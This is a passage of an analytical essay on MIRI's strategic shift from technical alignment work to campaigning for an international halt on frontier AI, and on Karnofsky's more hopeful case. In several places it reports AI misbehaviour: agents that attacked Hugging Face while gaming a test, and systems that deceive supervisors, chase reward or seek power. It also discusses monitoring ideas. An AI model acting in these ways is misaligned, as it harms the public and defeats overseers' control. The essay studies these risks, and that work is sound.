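Even if that was true, a group should compare how much its work would raise each approach's chance of success, rather than the chances themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment research has a 1% chance of saving humanity, and another year of the group's work would raise it to 1.1%. Suppose also that politics has only a 0.5% chance, but is so neglected that the same work would raise it to 1.5%. The group should choose politics, despite its lower starting chance. The critics' claim that regulation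 was neglected was therefore more important than their claim that it was likely to succeed, and much easier to defend.

Yudkowsky had paid some attention to politics. In the September 2021 chat, he had suggested that security officials might warn their foreign counterparts about AGI. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a response to his grim forecast, similarly argued that somebody had to explain the threat to the foreign policy community in terms its members used. Governments use sanctions and even war to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they couldn't consider such measures against AGI until that community understood the threat.

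But Yudkowsky doubted that people's attitudes could be changed. One LessWrong reader recalled that in July 2021 they told him it would help if working on dangerous research became embarrassing, and he answered, "That's not how human psychology works."

By the end of 2022 the argument had spread beyond the comments on his post. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, said that not building a machine that might destroy the world was a basic and obvious option to consider. She pointed out that societies had already halted or sharply limited some technologies, including human gene editing and nuclear energy. Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, objected to the timing. He replied that governments and the public didn't yet support even modest safety measures, so campaigning for such a costly one seemed unwise (Future Matters' *#6* summarises the exchange). Government and public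 attitudes were about to change.

### From the TIME article to a new strategy

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before Grace's essay. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave his interview to Bankless, and in March TIME published his article. Its main proposal was an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement, though the article is best known for the dispute over airstrikes. In a longer version on LessWrong, he said he might exempt systems trained only on biology, without text from the internet, but if the exemption complicated matters even slightly, he would drop it and shut everything down.

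Yudkowsky said he had wrongly assumed that such a proposal had no popular support. Bourgon wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected, and that their responses had been "pretty reasonable". The article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their P(doom).

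In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI had three objectives:

- Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of reckless hands.
- Communication: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work.
- Research: continue some alignment work, and add research that supports the other two.

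He expected the first two to take priority over research. He saw "a glimmer of hope" in the public discussion, but wrote that efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us". MIRI chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It had become more hopeful about politics and less hopeful about technical research. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI, which left little time for a field they thought had barely started on the real problem.

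If governments wouldn't agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Bourgon thought this groundwork might be useful if a major AI disaster short of extinction alarmed people.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a halt to make people smarter, for instance by "uploading" human minds to computers, and have those smarter people solve alignment. They think people at their present level of ability shouldn't attempt it at all. Readers objected that uploading may be decades away, so a short pause wouldn't be long enough, and that an uploaded person who ran fast enough to live through millions of subjective years might destroy everyone else by accident. Others replied that such a person would at least think much more like a human than an AI does. The plan makes the political task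 harder, because governments would have to maintain the halt for as long as this took.

One staff member disagreed with MIRI's new priorities in a note added to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength and that technical evidence would persuade government advisers better than philosophical arguments. The staff member also expected influencing decision-makers at the AI companies to achieve more than major regulation over the next one to three years. That forecast has held up fairly well, since the companies that paused training in 2026 did so without a law requiring it.

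A commenter on LessWrong worried that MIRI was treating its own way of thinking about alignment as the only one, and thought new philosophical ideas might still bring fast progress. Another critic, on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

### The treaty, the book and the money

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy with the stated aim of getting the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It spent much of that year hiring. In its end-of-year update, MIRI said it considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend frontier AI development. It didn't know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund its political work. One reader complained that the update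 hardly mentioned anything MIRI had done that year. A member of the communications team conceded this and said most of the effort had gone into "revving up".

The main result was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Its supporters included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and public figures as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. MIRI expects no net income from sales. It reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but admits that this may not lead to action.

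People still remember the old slogan despite the new campaign. Kraus's (2025) review of the book in Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, begins with the April 2022 post. But the book has a different tone. It calls the default outcome lethal, then adds that "the situation is not hopeless", because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and people can still prevent it. The closing chapter is titled "Where There's Life, There's Hope".

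MIRI's technical governance team wrote a draft treaty to accompany the book and later developed it into a fuller international agreement. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and MIRI researcher Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how countries could verify each other's compliance. But MIRI said its governance team was "only just beginning" to work out specifics, such as which laws a country would need in order to monitor AI chips. Vaniver had asked for this kind of detail in April 2022.

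MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years that December. According to its figures, the organisation shrank while it looked for a plan and grew again after finding one.

| Year | Spending | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Alignment research, with the largest team MIRI had employed |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | Reconsidering its strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Hiring for communications and governance |
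| 2025 | About $7.1 million | The book and the draft agreement |
| 2026 | About $8 million (median budget) | More staff and public campaigning |

MIRI had about $16 million in reserve at the end of 2024 and expected to have $10 million a year later. It wanted enough to cover two years of spending at the 2026 rate, so it asked for $6 million. A matching grant would cover up to $1.6 million of that. The communications team had grown to about seven full-time people, counting Yudkowsky and Soares.

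When some potential donors wanted to know what earlier money had achieved, Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, gave his own opinion. He considered both the book and MIRI's older mathematical work on how ideal agents reason clear successes. He thought MIRI's big research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He said MIRI suited donors who would pay for unusual projects, most of which would fail. That is a reasonable way to look for a surprise, but it gives outsiders little way to tell a good bet that failed from a bad one.

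### Did MIRI abandon the stance or apply it?

The public reaction in 2023 resembled the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had told people to be ready for. MIRI hadn't predicted it and had seen little hope in that direction, but changed its plans within a year. MIRI also had money in reserve and a long record of saying openly that AI might kill everyone. A group that had spent the previous years reassuring the public would have found it harder to write the TIME article.

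Yudkowsky had recommended private projects and secretive research groups as preparation for a technical breakthrough. They were not much help when the opportunity turned out to be political, and MIRI had to hire and train new teams to use it.

Yudkowsky's 2022 post contained a better argument for political action than he seems to have noticed. If a less careful company would carry on after DeepMind and Anthropic stopped, that is a reason to want a rule that binds every company, such as the moratorium he proposed a year later. His account of the danger had hardly changed by then, but he had become less sure that governments would never act.

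His critics can fairly say that he should have been less sure from the start. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit founded in 2021, had already tested whether people would listen. In less than a year, long before ChatGPT and mostly without outside funding, it placed four of its six opinion articles about AI and extinction in leading newspapers and met the head of a parliamentary committee on digital policy. A few articles in one country fall far short of a treaty, but they are evidence against the claim that nobody would listen.

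The post probably didn't delay MIRI much, because only a year passed between it and the TIME article. The larger delay began in late 2020, when MIRI started to reduce its research without another main plan. Even if Shulman was right that the public wasn't ready, MIRI could have spent some of the next two years on Vaniver's question, since drafting a law doesn't require public support. The governance team might then have had detailed proposals when politicians first became interested in 2023. Nobody knows how many people outside MIRI read the post and decided that politics was pointless.

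MIRI therefore applied the stance when it changed course, but the change also shows that one of the post's forecasts was too confident. Yudkowsky advised correcting such forecasts when the evidence goes against them, and he did. The advice would have worked better if he had also used it earlier to ask where his pessimism was least well tested. He had spent two decades on alignment and very little time on campaigning, so he had much less experience behind his low opinion of politics than behind his views on alignment.

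### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about hope now

Yudkowsky appears to have remained pessimistic. Currier (2025) quotes the opening of a New York Times profile, in which the reporter recalls that when they first met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares were "persistently unable to update their priors", since they had reached the same conclusion about modern neural networks as about the very different systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

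They did change their minds about politics, though, and this can raise the chance of survival without any change in their view of the technology. Let *h* be the chance that governments halt development for long enough, and suppose everyone survives if they do. Let *a* be the chance of surviving if somebody builds superintelligence anyway. Then

chance of survival = *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*

If *a* is 1% and a halt is impossible, the chance of survival is 1%. If the chance of a halt rises to 5%, the chance of survival rises to about 6%, a gain of 2.6 bits. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how the authors can expect superintelligence to kill everyone and still tell readers the situation isn't hopeless. The book's title is also conditional on someone building superintelligence.

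Soares has made this case in many interviews. He told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that countries needed to agree quickly to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. The writer Razib Khan used the headings "we are doomed (probably)" and "Hope in the age of AI" for his podcast episode *Nate Soares*. Soares was still touring with the book in February 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) announced that he would host him at the University of Texas at Austin.

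The public's attention was less steady. MIRI wrote in its fundraiser that news coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence. But the introduction to another interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said the public had "moved on" to using AI for work and children's birthday parties. Neither is a good measure of public opinion, because MIRI has a reason to see progress and podcast producers have a reason to look for a striking question. The attack on Hugging Face that July gave politicians a new reason to pay attention. It was close to the kind of disaster Bourgon had wanted to prepare for, and this time MIRI had a draft agreement to offer politicians.

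In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a 2026 essay written after the attack on Altman's home, Yudkowsky again put his hope in governments. He and Soares now ask the public to help prevent extinction, whereas in the 2022 post he asked researchers to stop depending emotionally on preventing it. A person can do both by campaigning for a treaty without expecting to get one. But voters and politicians have to believe a treaty is possible before they will work for it, and "death with dignity" would be a poor slogan for persuading them.

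## What if survival is likelier than the advocates believe?

Yudkowsky thought humanity could benefit from a lucky surprise only if it had prepared well. Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) argues that luck might be enough even if people prepare badly. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a "minimal-dignity" future in which the groups working on existential risk from AI stop growing and discover nothing very surprising. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in that future at more than 10%.

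In his scenario, somebody first builds AI of roughly human ability that is safe enough to do useful work. Karnofsky thinks that aligning such a system could turn out to be trivial or fiendishly hard, depending on several things nobody knows yet:

- whether supervisors can score its work accurately enough that deceiving them doesn't pay
- whether a system that has learned from human writing naturally does what its supervisor hopes for, or whatever earns the highest score
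- whether developers approve each step it takes, or only reward the results of long unsupervised work
- whether very capable systems tend to form ambitious goals at all.

If the answers are favourable, modest precautions might be enough. Companies could train "AI watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, while people check a random sample of the arguments. They could also attack their own systems to find bad behaviour and train it away. Karnofsky thinks they might do much of this for commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits.

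The world would then have a huge workforce of AI researchers. These researchers might find a cheap alignment method that everybody adopts, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict monitoring. They might also fix so many security holes that people can contain even very capable systems. Safe systems would then outnumber dangerous ones and help suppress them.

Karnofsky expects all of this to look like a "dumpster fire" up close, but he thinks most human successes do, including the eradication of smallpox. Flawed measures can still work, just as a bed net with big holes can still prevent malaria.

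If Karnofsky is right, survival depends less on dignified conduct than Yudkowsky believes. If human-level AI turns out to be easy to align, people may need very little preparation to take advantage of that luck. Good conduct would still matter. If humanity has a 10% chance of survival when it handles AI badly and a 30% chance when it handles AI well, handling it well adds almost two bits of dignity, but humanity could survive without it. Karnofsky warned readers not to relax, because he thought they were in a situation where extra effort does the most good.

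By 2025 Karnofsky thought the world was behaving worse, but he had become more hopeful. Wiblin, who interviewed him that July for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, reports that he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity stayed reckless. Karnofsky gave two technical reasons in the interview. Some popular accounts had expected AI to move quickly past the whole range of human ability, but researchers had already had about two and a half years to study systems that were capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over. Companies were also training AI mostly on short tasks such as coding, rather than on the open-ended assignments he had expected, like "make me money", which would teach a system that gathering power helps it succeed.

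Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and he acknowledges that this gives him a large financial stake in the company. His second reason has also looked weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Most of the agents were trying to game a test, which is closer to the cheating he had described than to a bid for power, but the attack showed that a system can do serious damage while pursuing a narrow goal.

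### What pessimists say in reply

Karnofsky puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and people should rarely be certain that such an event will happen. Soares thinks most of the ways AI could turn out end in ruin, which would make survival the specific event.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that people who introduce a new technology have rarely foreseen or controlled its long-term effects, as with social media. The commenter thought society would need a degree of control it has never had for AI to go well, and found it far-fetched that luck would provide it. But the commenter also thought such general arguments were weak compared with evidence about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve. That seems right, since each side can argue that the other's outcome would happen only under a narrow range of conditions.

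Soares has a more specific objection to the plan of getting help from human-level AI. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky summarises a late-2022 exchange in which Soares argued that training AI to do important scientific research, including alignment research, would be dangerous. As Karnofsky later recalled the argument, such a system would either fall short of human ability or acquire power-seeking motives on the way there. If so, there would never be a safe workforce of human-level AIs. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident of this after much more thought. That would still leave about a 30% chance that Soares is wrong, which is too high for doom to be nearly certain unless the rest of the plan is also very unlikely to work.

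Soares also doubts that people could make good use of such a workforce. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives his reasons:

1. Most research that helps people direct AI also helps them make it more powerful, and the power would probably come first.
2. Without a mature science of AI, it is extremely hard to build an organisation that can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones.
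3. Some parts of a system's design will have to rely on a theory that works on the first high-stakes attempt.

Karnofsky accepts that AI researchers would also speed up dangerous work, but he argues that safety research wouldn't have to keep pace for long, because one good alignment method or one decisive demonstration of danger could be enough. Soares's second obstacle is a strong objection to relying on an alignment method, since officials might adopt one that only appears to work. It is a weaker objection to relying on a demonstration of danger, because a break-in is much easier to recognise than a proof of safety. But people also have to act on what they recognise, and the attack on Hugging Face led to voluntary pauses but no rule binding every company.

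Karnofsky also compares AI systems to people. Many people would like to run the world, but most can't, so they follow the rules and do useful work. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Success without dignity* considered what people do when nobody can stop them. Autocracies seldom go well for the people they govern, and language models learn human ambition from their training text along with human kindness. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems too weak to take over would keep behaving well as they grew stronger, though it doesn't refute Karnofsky's hopes for them while they are weak.

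### Can a forecast of doom help to bring it about?

If Karnofsky is right about the odds, a forecast of near-certain doom could do real harm by driving researchers away. Suppose a researcher's career would add one hundredth of a bit to humanity's log odds of survival, but the forecast persuades her to quit. If humanity would otherwise have had a 0.1% chance of survival, her decision leads to about 56,000 more deaths on average, counting only people alive today. If the chance was about 50%, it leads to about 14 million, so discouraging her does about 250 times as much harm if the forecast is badly wrong.

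In his defence, Yudkowsky tells people to keep working, so a researcher who quits has accepted his forecast but ignored his advice. False optimism can also make people quit, if they conclude that others have the problem under control. Both points are fair, but someone who publishes a frightening forecast is still partly responsible for predictable reactions to it.

A pessimistic forecast can also make a race between companies look unavoidable. A manager who believes that a rival would soon destroy the world anyway has less reason to stop. Critch warned Yudkowsky about this kind of self-fulfilling pessimism.

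But people can think the race is unavoidable without expecting doom. Karnofsky told Wiblin that most AI companies don't want to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He thought that if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He does think that getting the risk very low would require government rules that apply to everyone. Altman's support for a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that some rivals are more willing to slow down than Karnofsky thought, though Zuckerberg's reaction fits his description.

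The most literal version of the worry is that AI systems will read stories about dangerous AI and imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four small language models from scratch on different text. They told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with a safe and a harmful option. For some of the scenarios, they had written documents about AI systems in similar situations and added them to two models' training text. They wrote no such documents for the other scenarios, so that they could see whether any effect would spread.

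| Training text | Harmful choices, scenarios like the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So training on documents about AI did affect the models' choices. The extra bad examples had a small effect, which didn't spread to other scenarios or last through the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did find other ways of adding such documents that caused lasting harm. The good examples had a much larger effect, and most of it remained after the later training.

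The experiment is only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's post, because the added documents described AI systems misbehaving rather than people predicting extinction. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and they chose between written options rather than acting in the world. If the results do carry over, pessimists still wouldn't have to keep quiet, because developers can add examples of AI systems behaving well, which made up only about 1% of the training text in the experiment.

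### Do extreme claims discredit milder ones?

One commenter on the 2022 post expected some time to pass between the first AGI and the first AI likely to kill everyone, and thought people could still do useful alignment work in between. The commenter feared that Yudkowsky was undermining his credibility for that period. AI enthusiasts would point out that AGI had arrived and everybody was still alive, and they would ridicule him, MIRI and probably the wider rationality community. He could reply that he had never said AGI would kill everyone right away, but they would find old quotations that sounded as if he had.

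Such mockery would be mostly unfair, since "AGI Ruin" is about systems capable of killing everyone, and early AGI might not be that capable. A period of survival is also weak evidence against a forecast with no date. Suppose a pessimist's model gives a 30% chance that everyone will be dead two years after the first AGI, and an optimist's model gives 1%. Someone who initially considers both models equally likely, and is still alive after two years, should lower their confidence in the pessimist's model only from 50% to about 41%. But few people will do this calculation. Pessimists could protect themselves by saying in advance when they expect the danger and what would change their minds.

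By 2022, another commenter's brother was already ignoring AGI risk because he saw Yudkowsky as the field's respected "alarmist" and found the community "culty". But the brother's main examples were Yudkowsky's handling of a strange thought experiment and secrecy about some of his own experiments, so a milder forecast might not have won him over. Others replied that far fewer people would worry about AI if Yudkowsky had never written about it.

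Both effects can be real, and nobody has measured which is larger. Extreme forecasts have at least not stopped milder ones from spreading, since the median estimate among AI researchers doubled between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. People can also reject Yudkowsky's number and still take the danger seriously. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, called that figure insane, and encouraged readers to take jobs in alignment.

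Milder warnings attract ridicule too. In September 2026 Defector, an American sports and culture website, mocked an Anthropic engineer who had put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Its writer found the claim laughable because he saw current AI as little more than autocorrect, so pessimists couldn't have avoided that reaction by giving a lower estimate.

### Do predictions of doom help AI companies?

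In the same article, the writer noted that the engineers who predicted catastrophe weren't begging the world to halt AI development, and that most people who make such predictions from inside the industry keep their jobs. He argued that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and ask only how to build it, not whether to. He suspected them of marketing and vanity, but allowed that they might sincerely believe what they said. In that case, he wrote, they don't believe that people can decide together not to allow a technology that might kill everyone.

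He compared their attitude to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes anyone who foresaw it and didn't help build it. He thought that in both cases people treat an imagined future as fixed and adjust to it when they could refuse it.

The accusation is much less convincing against Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt, than against people who work at AI companies. His 2022 post is more open to it, because he wrote there that nobody would listen and that somebody would build the dangerous system anyway. A company could quote that passage to excuse its own work.

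Karnofsky is a better target for criticism. He would like AI progress to be slower but works at a leading AI company, partly because he expects its rivals to race whatever it does. He argues that such a company can develop cheap safety measures and get the others to adopt them. That may be true, but the argument also suits his employer, so outsiders have good reason to want independent evidence.

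A prediction that helps a company may still be correct. Defector offers no evidence that talk of extinction brings in customers or investors, and such talk seems just as likely to bring in regulators. Calling AI a glorified autocorrect was also a poor argument two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The writer's best point is that a person can be right about the danger and still be too quick to assume that nobody can stop it.

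### How much of the advice survives if the forecast is wrong?

Defenders can answer that the stance gives good advice whatever the odds. If one project adds more bits than another, it does more good at any starting odds, so pessimists and optimists should both choose it. The case for honesty and against desperate schemes doesn't require a high P(doom) either.

They can add that a frank forecast is easier to correct than a hidden one. Bensinger said he upvoted the 2022 post mainly because it encouraged people to say candidly how they saw the situation. Christiano and Karnofsky could write detailed replies to Yudkowsky because he had said what he thought. But critics also need his reasons. The commenter who feared ridicule complained that Yudkowsky put too little effort into explaining his model, and Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had tried hard to understand the pessimists' view and failed.

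How hard someone should work depends on the odds of survival, which is the first problem with the claim that the advice works at any odds. Yudkowsky eased off because he thought the best time for effort had passed. If the chance of survival was near 50%, he slowed down when his work would have mattered most.

Measuring dignity in bits of log-odds also fails to settle how much risk to take when people disagree about the current chance of survival. Suppose a drastic plan would set that chance at 10%, whatever it was before. Someone who thinks it is now 1% should welcome the plan, which would add about 3.5 bits, but someone who thinks it is 50% should oppose the plan, which would subtract about 3.2.

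The choice between research and politics depends on the odds too. A halt to AI development saves more lives if people would otherwise almost certainly die, while research gains more when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose a research programme would add half a bit to the chance of surviving superintelligence, and a political campaign would create a 1% chance of a halt that guarantees survival. If there is no chance of a halt without the campaign, the gains are:

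| Chance of survival without either | Gain from research | Gain from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |
| 50% | 8.6 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

With these invented numbers, the pessimist should campaign and the optimist should do research. Either choice could change if one kind of work turned out to be much easier than the other.

Karnofsky also observed in *Success without dignity* that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little except buying time and supporting brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He thought many ordinary things could help, such as better security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that some people preferred the first view because they disliked public relations and wanted to concentrate on intellectual work. That suspicion fits MIRI less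 well than it did in early 2023, since MIRI has taken up public campaigning while remaining deeply pessimistic.
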